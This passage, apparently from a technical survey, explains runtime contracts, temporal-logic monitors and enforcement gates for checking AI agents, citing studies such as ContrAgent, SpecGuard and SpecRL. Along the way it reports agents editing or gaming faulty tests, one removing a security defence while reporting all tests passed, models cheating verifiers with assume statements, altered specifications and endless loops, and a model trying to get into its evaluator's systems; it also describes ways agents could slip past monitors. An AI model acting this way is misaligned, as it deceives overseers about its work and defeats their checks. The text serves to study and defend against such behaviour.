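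A contract check covers only the calls that happen. One of the paper's examples is a function that subtracts one from its input, with a contract stating that a non-negative input never gives a negative output. The function breaks this contract, but the monitor detects the violation only when someone calls the function with 0. Developers can look for such violations before a user triggers them by running QuickCheck, a Haskell testing tool that generates random inputs. Hinze and colleagues expect QuickCheck to work better on programs with good contracts. Developers can use the postcondition to check the output for each random input without working out the right answer in advance.

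This method can catch trace B, but the date function is a harder case than sorting. The obvious way to recognise a valid 29 February is to apply the leap-year rule, so a complete postcondition would restate the solution. Hinze and colleagues offer another option, which is to require the new function to agree with a trusted one. If a standard library already validates dates, a monitor can compare the two results on every call. A function that hard-codes 29 February 2028 would break the contract when someone enters 29 February 2032. But a developer who has a trusted function for the same job rarely needs an agent to write another, unless the new one is meant to be faster.

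Contracts are most useful when a correct result is hard to produce but easy to check. The integer square root of n is the non-negative whole number r for which r² ≤ n < (r + 1)², and a monitor can check that with two multiplications, regardless of how the function found r. A program can easily check that a delivery route visits every address, but not that it is the shortest possible. For a request like "make this code easier to maintain", nobody has a postcondition that a program can evaluate.

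### Who is to blame?

When a contract check fails, the kind of clause that failed indicates which code is at fault. According to Meyer, a broken precondition means there is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition means there is a bug in the routine.

This becomes harder when one function receives another as an input. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, consider a function g that takes a function f. The contract allows g to call f only with whole numbers above 9, and f must return a number from 0 to 99. So must g. In arrow notation, where the input is on the left and the output on the right, the contract is:

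(above 9 → 0 to 99) → 0 to 99

A monitor waits until something calls f, then checks the number going in and the number coming out, because checking f at the moment g receives it would mean trying every possible input. To assign blame, the monitor counts the arrows that have the violated condition somewhere on their left. The responsible party is g if the count is even and g's caller if it is odd.

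| Condition | Arrows to its right that apply to it | Who is to blame if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| f receives a number above 9 | two | g, which called f |
| f returns a number from 0 to 99 | one | g's caller, which supplied f |
| g returns a number from 0 to 99 | none | g |

If g calls f with 0, g is at fault. If g calls f with 10 and gets −10 back, whoever supplied f is at fault. The error may surface much later, in code that someone else wrote. In Findler and Felleisen's example, plug-ins register functions that the main program runs only when a user opens the settings window. If an agent wrote a faulty plug-in, the monitor can still trace the violation to that plug-in.

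A mistake in a contract can make the monitor blame the wrong component. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* includes a contract for adding an entry to a table of limited size. According to the explanation, the caller must make sure the table is not full, but the written precondition is `count <= capacity`, which is also true of a full table. A caller can therefore try to add an entry to a full table and pass the precondition check. The routine then has to leave out the entry, which breaks its postcondition, or exceed the capacity, which breaks the invariant. Either way, the monitor blames the routine for the caller's mistake. Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020) tested whether blame has a systematic relationship to the location of bugs in *Does Blame Shifting Work?* and concluded that it mostly does.

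### Assumptions and guarantees

Preconditions and postconditions describe a single call, but an agent's duties last for a whole task, so its contract has to describe traces. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general model of such contracts for embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as cars. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of traces in which the environment behaves as it should, and the guarantee G is the set in which the component does what it must.

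Let T be the set of traces that a component can produce, and ¬A the set of traces outside A. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, give definitions that amount to the following:

- The component satisfies the contract if T ∩ A ⊆ G. In words, every trace that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee.
- The contract is consistent if some component can satisfy it, which requires G ∪ ¬A to be non-empty.
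- The contract is compatible if some environment can meet the assumption, which requires A to be non-empty.

Consistency is a weak test because a contract can pass it even when its guarantees contradict each other. Suppose a contract assumes that the tests are correct, and guarantees both that the agent edits the date function and that it edits no files. The contract is still consistent, because an agent whose every run involved faulty tests would satisfy it. Xiao and colleagues therefore also check whether all the assumptions and guarantees in a set of contracts can be true together. This contract fails that check, so the developer learns of the problem before giving the contract to an agent.

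The definitions also determine when one component may replace another. A new contract (A′, G′) can replace (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For contracts written so that G contains every trace outside A, this means A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. Meyer has the same rule for subcontracting in Eiffel, where a new version of a routine may weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition, but not the reverse. So if a coding agent's contract includes a promise not to edit tests and the agent delegates part of its work, the second agent's contract must include that promise too.

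### ContrAgent and the $50 refund

ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to agents that call tools. It divides predicates into two groups. The agent's actions determine some, such as which tool it calls, with what arguments and how often. The environment determines the rest, including tool results, user messages, permissions and the actions of other agents. An assumption may use only environment predicates, while a guarantee may use both kinds.

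The assumption and the guarantee are both LTLf formulas. After each event, the monitor gives the contract one of three values:

- IDLE, if no continuation can satisfy the assumption
- FAIL, if some continuation can still satisfy the assumption but none can satisfy the guarantee
- ACTIVE, in all other cases.

When the run ends, the value is IDLE if the assumption is false, FAIL if the assumption is true but the guarantee is false, and ACTIVE if both are true.

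In the paper's example, a customer-service agent needs approval before it issues a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The assumption is simply "true", so the contract always applies. The guarantee can be written as:

`(¬refund U approval) ∧ G (refund → amount ≤ 42)`

The contract starts as ACTIVE and stays ACTIVE when approval arrives. The agent then proposes a refund of $50. `refund` is true and `amount ≤ 42` is false, so no continuation can satisfy the guarantee. The contract changes to FAIL before the refund goes through.

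If approval never comes, an agent that correctly issues no refund still ends with FAIL under the same guarantee, because "until" requires approval to happen eventually. A better guarantee is the weaker "no refund before approval", which an agent can satisfy by never issuing a refund. Xiao and colleagues use this form in a similar rule about policy checks. Moving approval into the assumption, as something the environment has to supply, would work less well, because a run without approval would then end as IDLE even if the agent had paid the refund.

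### When the task is impossible

As the refund example shows, a false assumption suspends the whole guarantee, including anything it prohibits. For the coding agent, it is therefore safer to use two contracts:

- The test-file contract assumes nothing and guarantees that the agent never edits a test file.
- The repair contract assumes that the tests are correct and guarantees that the submitted code passes an untouched copy of them.

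| Task | What the agent does | Test-file contract | Repair contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | repairs the function | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Correct tests | edits the failing test and leaves the bug | FAIL | FAIL |
| One faulty test | reports the fault and stops | ACTIVE | IDLE |
| One faulty test | edits that test to get a pass | FAIL | IDLE |

The agent that reports the faulty test scores zero, just like one that tried and failed. The first agent's contracts show that the task is at fault, so the developer should correct the test instead of retraining the agent.

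The agent that edits the faulty test has broken a rule, but it had no legitimate way to get a full score, so this is a different finding from cheating on a task with correct tests. Every task in the coding environments that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built has this problem, because one test always expects a wrong output. Their gaming rates therefore describe what agents do when honest work can't succeed, and the rates on ordinary tasks may be quite different. But an agent can still break a contract when its task is impossible. When AISI's staff accidentally set a test with no solution, the model tried to get into AISI's own systems. This would have broken a contract whose prohibition on such attempts didn't depend on any assumption.

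To report IDLE, the monitor needs information showing that the assumption is false. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had this information because they planted the faulty tests themselves. In an ordinary project, a program can detect when two tests require different outputs for the same input, but it generally can't detect that a single test is wrong.

An agent may also be able to make an assumption false. ContrAgent assigns tool results to the environment, although the agent's actions often affect them. Suppose the repair contract assumes that no two tests contradict each other, and the monitor checks this by running a tool on the agent's working copy. An agent that couldn't fix the bug could add a test that contradicts an existing one, and the contract would become IDLE. The developer can prevent this by checking the assumption on a copy that the agent can't change.

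In Meyer's scheme, a routine has no obligations if its precondition is false. That is too lenient for agents, which can at least report the problem. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes contracts that specify what an agent must do when information is missing. Each required item has one of four statuses: found, not found, lookup failed or out of date. Unless every item is found, the agent must name the missing item and either decline to answer or refer the case to a person. For example, it can't treat a database timeout as evidence that a facility has no spare capacity. In the data-entry environment, where the file that should contain the task is empty, such a contract would forbid the agent to invent an answer. Song illustrates the method with constructed examples but does not measure how often agents comply.

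### Contracts that allow for occasional failure

Because language models are random, an agent may comply in one run and not in the next. Varun Pratap Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts framework therefore sets a minimum probability of compliance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) restates the framework and tests one of its main assumptions. A contract contains preconditions, hard rules the agent must never break, soft rules it may break if it recovers in time, and recovery actions for the soft rules.

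An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if two things are true whenever the preconditions hold:

- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that the agent satisfies falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within k steps.

With p = 0.95, an agent can break a hard rule in one session out of 20 and still satisfy the contract. An agent that severely overstated its success in 2% of sessions, the rate Zhang found, could satisfy a contract with a hard rule against such overstatements.

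The framework evaluates each step without looking at earlier ones, so it can express the claim rule only if the recorded state includes whether the tests have passed since the last edit.

It also includes a measure of drift, which combines the share of broken rules with how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a compliant reference session. In the model, drift increases at a natural rate α, recovery pulls it back at a rate γ, and the long-run average is α/γ. This result depends on real agents drifting as the model describes, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not estimate either rate from data.

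The original framework multiplies probabilities for two agents working in sequence. If each agent complies with probability 0.95 and the handoff between them is sound with probability 0.99, the pair should comply with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.89. The calculation assumes that the second agent's chance of complying doesn't depend on whether the first agent complied, provided the handoff is sound.

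Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this independence assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the cases in which at least one did. For a chain in which both agents must succeed, this overlap means that multiplying their success rates underestimates the chain's reliability, which is a safe error. Assuming independence is unsafe when the second agent is a backup, because it overestimates reliability. If two agents each fail on 40% of tasks, independence implies that both fail on 16%. With a 90% overlap, both fail on about 38%, so the backup barely helps.

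Using a different model for one agent reduced the overlap. Choosing that model from another company had no consistent further effect. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from having different blind spots.

The second paper replaces multiplication with a lower bound that doesn't assume independence. It takes the measured rates at which individual agents and groups of agents succeed, considers every pattern of joint success consistent with them, and reports the lowest rate at which all the agents could succeed together. If each of four agents succeeds 75% of the time and nothing else is known, they might never all succeed on the same task, so the bound is zero. More measurements can raise the bound. For one set of four agents, data on individuals and pairs gave a bound of about 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised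 it to about 41%.

This bound still assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It applies only to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that the developer measured. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 may, the measured sessions would not represent its behaviour in use, and the bound would be unreliable. The bound also covers only compliance with the written rules, so an agent that produced trace B every time could have a perfect record.

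## What happens when the rules are wrong or too weak?

A developer can write a rule that misstates the intent, or one so weak that almost any behaviour satisfies it. The monitor still gives correct verdicts on the rule as written, so its output may not reveal the mistake.

### From a sentence to a formula

Developers write some rules by hand, often after seeing an agent misbehave. Other rules start as sentences in a document, such as a company's refund policy, and a person or a language model translates them into formulas.

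Policy sentences usually leave questions open. For example, "Refunds need a manager's approval" doesn't specify whether one approval covers several refunds, or whether an approval expires. Whoever writes the rule as an LTL formula decides both questions, and may not notice doing so.

Even a fairly clear sentence is easy to mistranslate. The table applies four attempts to translate "every refund is preceded by approval" to three finished runs of a customer-service agent.

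| Formula | Approval, then a refund | A question, then a refund without approval | A question, with no approval or refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G (refund → (true S approval))` | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| `refund → (true S approval)` | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| `¬refund U approval` | satisfied | violated | violated |
| `G (approval → F refund)` | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

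Only the first formula is right. The second lacks the outer "always", so it applies only to the first event. The third, like the refund guarantee in the ContrAgent example, flags an agent that never had a reason to ask for approval. The fourth reverses the order, so it requires every approval to lead to a refund.

People who know LTL make mistakes like these. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports several rounds of tests on learners and researchers over two years. Participants made more errors translating English into LTL than reading a formula or judging whether a trace satisfied it. Recurring mistakes included leaving out the outer "always" and forgetting that "until" requires the second event to happen.

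Language models are good at translating short, exact descriptions into formal specifications. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tested this on VERINA, a benchmark of 187 competition-style programming tasks with human-written specifications. Software proved that 180 of the generated specifications were equivalent to the human ones. This result probably overstates how well a model would translate a policy into LTL, because the specifications describe what a function returns, not the order of events, and a competition problem is much more precise than a refund policy.

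No software can prove that a formula matches an English sentence, but a developer can at least try the formula on example runs. Some of those runs should be ones that ought to fail, because on the two honest runs in the table, the second and fourth formulas look just as good as the first.

### Rules satisfied by doing nothing

A trace with no refunds vacuously satisfies the rule "every refund is preceded by approval", because there is no refund for the rule to apply to. In general, a trace satisfies a rule vacuously if some part of the rule could be replaced with anything and the trace would still satisfy the rule.

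Replacing `(true S approval)` with `false` in `G (refund → (true S approval))` gives a stricter rule, `G ¬refund`, "there is never a refund". If a run also satisfies this rule, approval played no role in the verdict. A developer can therefore detect vacuous passes by running a monitor for `G ¬refund` alongside the first.

A run with no refunds correctly passes a rule that refunds need approval, but counting these vacuous passes can make the compliance rate misleading. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and pays refunds in 20 of them, ten without approval. It complies with the rule in 99% of all conversations, but in only half of those where the rule applied.

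A rule can also become vacuous by accident. If the predicate `refund` looks for calls to a tool named `issue_refund`, and the company replaces that tool with `send_credit`, the predicate is never true and every run passes. An agent that has both tools could produce the same result by paying customers through `send_credit`. The monitor for `G ¬refund` would also help here, because a sudden drop to zero refunds is easy to notice.

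### Training against a formal verifier

Weak rules become more of a problem when developers train a model against them, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training a model against contracts in Dafny, a programming language. Dafny's verifier is much stricter than a runtime check because it tries to prove that a program meets its contract for every permitted input.

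The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a description of a programming problem, a contract and an empty function body to fill in. Tan trained it on 618 problems and held out another 265. The reward was 1 if the verifier proved the program correct, 0.1 if the program compiled but the proof failed, and 0 otherwise. The reward was also 0 if the program changed the contract or used certain commands that bypass the proof.

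The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned a partial credit of 0.1, so the share of programs the verifier accepted at the peak must have been between 53% and 58%. The lower figure assumes that all the rejected programs compiled, and the higher figure assumes that none did.

Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out problems, which the software had logged at regular intervals during training. They revealed two main shortcuts:

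- Some contracts were trivial. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero. The model returned 0 for every input, which the verifier correctly accepted.
- Some contracts leaked the solution. In a problem about the area of a farm, the contract included a helper function that calculated a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model simply called the helper.

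The first program is useless to a user, but the second returns the right answer, and many programmers would have written it the same way. Calling the helper was a problem only because the exercise was supposed to teach the model to work out the algorithm.

Tan examined only the five logged problems and did not count shortcuts across all 265, so we don't know how often either shortcut occurred or how much of the 0.581 came from them. The logged answers did become short and repetitive early in training, which is consistent with the use of shortcuts.

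The checks against cheating could not have caught either shortcut. Tan's "hack rate" is the share of verified programs that changed the contract or used a forbidden command. A program that returns 0 does neither, so it counts as an honest success.

Tan's remedy was to remove problems with bad contracts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each of the 2,334 problems in a larger collection for difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract leaked. The filter kept 1,149 problems. Only 196 of the 677 problems from the original source passed, but the filter also removed easy problems, so not all of the other 481 had faulty contracts.

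On the filtered problems, the same kind of training reached a peak reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from 0.581 partly reflects harder problems, so it does not measure how much the model had been gaming before. A later version verified 31.1% of the held-out problems, but Tan had also switched to a larger model and allowed it four attempts per problem.

### Assuming what should be proved

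A model can also cheat in the proof itself. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes an effort to generate millions of verified programs for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust that is roughly comparable to Dafny's. The models had to add proofs to programs, and they found three ways to get a "verified" result without a proof.

| What the model does | Why the verifier accepts it | What blocks it |
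|---|---|---|
| Changes the specification, for example by turning the postconditions into preconditions | it has nothing left to prove | comparing a hash of each function's specification before and after |
| Adds an `assume` statement containing the postcondition | it treats assumptions as true | rejecting any assumption that was not in the original program |
| Adds an endless loop before the function returns | the function never returns, so no returned value can be wrong | requiring a proof that every loop ends |

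The endless loop is another case of vacuous satisfaction. "Every returned value is correct" holds when the function never returns a value, just as the approval rule holds when the agent never pays a refund.

Changing the specification was the most common of the three, and smaller models were especially prone to cheating. The paper gives no counts and doesn't measure the effect of the checks separately. It does warn that without the checks, the models would cheat more and more, because each round of training used the programs that had passed the previous round.

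Bans like these work well against the tricks they name, because a program can reliably search for a forbidden keyword. But the list may be incomplete, as the third trick shows. Verus's developers had to change the verifier itself to block that one.

Faulty specifications can also end up in datasets that other researchers use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, inspected a set of Dafny problems that had been translated for Verus and found many with preconditions or postconditions that were always true, which made the programs trivial to verify. They had a language model judge each problem five times with slightly different prompts and filtered the set by majority vote, which left 67 problems. They don't report how many they removed, but a model's score on the unfiltered set would have counted trivial proofs as successes.

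### Testing how strong a specification is

A developer can measure how weak a contract is and then improve it, rather than delete it and be left with fewer contracts. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this using input-output pairs that a good specification must reject. The method runs a program on some input, records the output, and replaces it with a wrong one. A specification that accepts the resulting pair is too weak.

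One example is a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification requires only that, for a non-empty list, the result is at least as large as every number in it. A stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
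| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification rejects one in four wrong outputs, and the stronger one rejects three in four. Neither covers the empty list. The same method would show that the sorting contract that compares only the lengths of two lists is too weak.

Huang and colleagues used the share of rejected outputs as a reward to train models that write Dafny specifications for existing code. This share determined half of the maximum reward, and a model could earn that half only if the verifier had accepted the specification. A specification earned nothing if it used `assume` or was trivial, such as one with a postcondition of "true" or a precondition of "false".

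They compared this with a reward based on Re:Form, an earlier training method. The Re:Form reward requires a proof that the new specification implies a reference specification, and so is at least as strong. The largest models they trained had 7 billion parameters and made eight attempts at each of 232 programs:

| Training | Specifications verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 21.4% |
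| Re:Form-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SpecRL reward | 16.8% | 27.0% |

SpecRL improved both measures, while the Re:Form-style reward did not make these specifications better at rejecting wrong outputs. But even after SpecRL training, the specifications accepted nearly three quarters of the wrong outputs.

One example shows where the reference-based reward stops helping. A function searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The reference specification requires only that a match exists if the function reports one, so a function that always answers "not found" would satisfy it. The model trained with the Re:Form-style reward added that the function must report a match if the first item has the name. This specification was stronger than the reference, so it received the full reward, but it still accepted three of the eight wrong outputs. The SpecRL model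 required the function to report a match exactly when one existed anywhere in the list, which ruled out all eight.

The rejection score can be gamed too, because a specification that rejects every output gets a perfect score. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model without the reward for passing the verifier. On a single attempt, its rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but it produced fewer verifiable specifications than before reinforcement learning. Training needs both rewards because the verifier catches specifications that are too strict for the code, and checking against wrong outputs catches those that are too loose.

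Both checks treat the existing code as correct. If an agent has hard-coded 29 February 2028 into the date function, the highest-scoring specification is one that accepts only that leap day. SpecRL is therefore suited to describing code that a developer already trusts. To test a specification against the intended behavior, a person would have to supply the wrong outputs, or at least check that they are wrong.

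### Conflicts within a set of rules

Rules can also be individually sensible and impossible to follow together. Xiao and colleagues' check for whether a set of contracts can all be true at once finds some of these conflicts. But vacuity can hide others. Suppose one rule requires a test run after every edit, and a security policy forbids the agent to run any code:

- `G (edit → F test)`
- `G ¬test`

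An agent that never edits anything satisfies both rules, so a simple consistency check passes. The developer also has to check whether the agent can do its job under these rules. Adding `F edit`, "the agent eventually edits a file", makes the set impossible to satisfy and reveals the conflict. An agent under such rules has to break one of them or do nothing. If it breaks one, the monitor reports a violation that the developer's mistake caused.

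### Proving that a task is broken

The most important conflict for a coding agent is between the task and its tests. Agents often respond to a faulty test by gaming it. In one case Biyani and Dvijotham describe, the task required the agent to preserve a defence against hijacked login sessions, but an altered test could not pass with that defence in place. The agent removed the defence and reported that all the tests passed.

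Their system, SpecGuard, released in October 2026, looks for such conflicts before an agent starts work. It uses Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program called the kernel checks proofs. Three language-model agents prepare the proof:

1. The first reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that represents the intended behaviour.
2. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
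3. The third writes a connector, which feeds each test's inputs to the first agent's program and compares the result with what the test demands.

The first agent can't see the tests because it might otherwise copy their mistakes into the specification. If the two sides disagree, Lean checks a proof that no program f can satisfy both:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

In one task, a function in the web framework Django should always print years with four digits, but the altered test expects "001" for the year 1. The specification pads the number with zeros to give "0001", so Lean can show the conflict by running the calculation. The proof is easy, and most of the difficulty is in writing two translations that are faithful and compatible.

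SpecGuard reports a conflict, no conflict or an inconclusive result. It supports some conflicts with a Lean proof and others only with the result of running the specification against the test. Biyani and Dvijotham tested it on 349 SWE-bench tasks in which they had altered a test to contradict the description. They also ran it on the unaltered tasks to measure false alarms. For comparison, a model with access to the code and tests judged each task by a majority of five votes.

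| Method | Conflicts detected | Of all tasks, proved | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
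| Model as judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. But SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer broken tasks, mainly because its result was inconclusive on about a third of them. A developer who held back the inconclusive tasks as well as the flagged ones would stop about 92% of the broken tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. For half of the broken tasks, SpecGuard also supplies a proof that a developer can recheck without trusting the model that wrote it.

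The proof covers only the Lean versions of the description and the test, so someone still has to check the translations. An expert who read 60 of the proved cases judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. None of the 15 cases from Claude Fable 5 or the 15 from Claude Opus 5 was judged spurious, but the audit was too small to establish how reliable either model is.

One proof was vacuous. The altered test required saving a chart to raise an error, but the specification could not represent errors, so the connector returned "fails" without comparing the specification with the test. SpecGuard's verdict was correct, but the theorem would have held whatever the test required.

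Some tests are unrelated to the description. In one task, the description was about stacking matrices but the altered test checked matrix multiplication, and SpecGuard correctly returned an inconclusive result. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test covered behaviour that the description never specified. GPT-5.6 Sol still produced proofs for 32% of these tasks. The proofs presumably relied on the existing code or on the model's own idea of what the program should do.

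Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69% to the connector and none to Lean's proof checking. Giving SpecGuard the original tests alongside the altered ones raised GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate from 57.0% to 73.9%, because the system could then identify which condition had changed. Developers might have a correct earlier version if someone tampered with a test, but not if the test was wrong from the start.

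SpecGuard's evaluation also included 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects. The tool found nine and proved eight of them, wrongly cleared one, and was inconclusive on twelve. A proven conflict is evidence that the repair contract is wrong to assume the tests are correct. The developer can then fix the test before an agent has a reason to game it.

SpecGuard finds tests that contradict the intent, but it can't find tests that are too weak. A test that checks only 29 February 2028 agrees with the description of a working date function, so SpecGuard has no conflict to report, and an agent can still pass by hard-coding the answer.

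## Can a monitor prevent gaming as well as report it?

In trace A, the coding agent edits the failing test at the third event. A monitor that reads the log afterwards can only report the edit. A monitor that receives the request before the edit happens can block it. Blocking or changing actions is called enforcement, and it works for fewer rules than detection does.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

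In 2000, Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if all it can do is stop the program. His security automaton checks each action before it happens and halts the run at the first one that would violate the rule. It can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some run violates it even though the program could still have gone on to comply at every point. The monitor must then either risk stopping a program that would have complied or let the violation through.

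Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended this in 2005 with edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert them later. The rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation is not a safety property, because the confirmation could always still come. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back the payment until the program sends the confirmation, then releasing both.

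*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a gate that must decide immediately on each of an AI agent's actions can't enforce a rule that a payment must be followed by a confirmation, if the payment is irreversible. Ray requires that a gate never let a forbidden effect through (soundness) and never block or change an action in a run that complies (transparency). If the gate allows the payment, it can't take it back when no confirmation follows, but if it blocks the payment, it may be interfering with an agent that was about to confirm it. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements only for safety properties, and only if it can tell from what it stores whether the next action would complete a bad prefix. Allowing the gate to substitute a different action doesn't let it enforce any more rules.

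Holding actions back is also awkward because an agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it chooses the next. If the confirmation has to quote a receipt number, the agent can't write it until the payment goes through. File edits are easier to hold back because a developer can let the agent work on a copy of the project and merge the changes only if they pass the checks.

A gate can enforce some obligations by controlling when the agent may finish. The repair rule, which requires every failing test run to be followed eventually by a passing one, is not a safety property, but a gate can enforce a related rule that is: the agent submits only if its latest test run passed. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that follow written procedures. It rejects the agent's request to finish while a required step is outstanding, up to a limit on the number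 of calls.

Ray's theorem takes the predicates as given, but some predicates, such as whether an email contains personal information, need a fallible judge. Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attack goals. With the target miss rate set at 5%, the calibration method made every judge block everything. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attack goals but wrongly blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. The 5% result is weak evidence about the judges, because the method calibrated on about half of the 35 attack goals at a time, too few to certify a 5% miss rate for any judge. The judges also saw only short instructions, without the context that a gate would normally have.

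### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando sets out four conditions that together guarantee that no forbidden effect occurs. They apply to a safety property of completed effects, such as payments or changes to files.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through a point where the gate can hold it | the gate covers the file-editing tool, but the agent changes a test by running a script |
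| The system handles decisions and effects one at a time | two refunds are each within a shared limit, and the gate approves both before either goes through |
| The gate rejects every effect that would break the rule, and the system waits for its decision | a language model labels a forbidden command as harmless |
| If the gate rejects a request or stops working, the effect does not happen | the system lets requests through when the monitor times out |

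The proof is by induction. The rule holds before the agent has done anything. Suppose it holds for the effects so far. If the gate blocks the next effect, the sequence of effects doesn't change. If the gate releases it, the third and fourth conditions ensure that the longer sequence also follows the rule. The rule therefore holds after every effect.

The first condition is often the hardest to meet for a coding agent, because a command line offers many ways to change a file. Security engineers use the term reference monitor for a trusted component that checks every relevant action and that nothing can bypass. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a reference monitor for AI agents, with rules that can refer to the whole run so far. But *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) points out that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, which excludes work delegated to another company's agent.

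Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the rule as written. *Tether* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, so it is hard to tell by reading them what they prevent together. The paper proves in Lean that no sequence of allowed actions can break any of seven safety invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. The proof would fail if the rules left a gap that allowed an invariant to be broken, but someone still has to choose the right invariants.

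### Attempts and effects

Suppose the agent tries to edit a test and the gate blocks the edit. If `edit_test` is true whenever the agent attempts an edit, the attempt permanently violates the rule `G ¬edit_test`, even though the test file is unchanged. A gate that blocks every action while its monitor reports a violation will then also block the agent's honest repair of the date function. Ferrando notes that the monitor is correct here, but that its verdict does not show that the later requests are unsafe. A developer may want the run to stop at that point, but should choose that behavior deliberately.

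The alternative is a gate that checks whether the pending action, added to the effects that have already happened, would break the rule. The refused edit never became an effect, so the repair can go ahead. Xiao and colleagues' system similarly removes each rejected call from the monitored trace. Resetting the monitor after a rejection is riskier because it could also erase the record that someone granted or withdrew approval.

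A separate monitor should still record the attempts, because an agent that tried to edit a test has shown it is willing to game the task, even if the gate stopped it.

Ferrando tested a recoverable gate on scripted incident-response workflows with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked approvals and their timing, and another checked where reports were going and what they contained. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe requests, some of which came after a rejection. The test shows that the gate works on chosen cases, but because the requests were scripted, it doesn't show how often the gate would stop a real agent.

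### Enforcing known procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with a real agent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written procedures. The procedure permits the user's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the system blocks the request. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was tested on 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

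| Setup | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent checks each call | 90% | 98% |

The second language model was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most of the legitimate work. Giving the agent the procedure in its prompt worked well when the procedure was short. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of the permitted requests, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%. Safety with ContrAgent stayed at 98%, but success fell to 68%.

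The contracts caught less when tested on a wider range of behaviour. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75%. Correcting the most influential predicate raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute most of the misses to violations the contracts did not cover. Two of the three authors are at Sponsio Labs, and the ContrAgent code began as a version of the company's open-source software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

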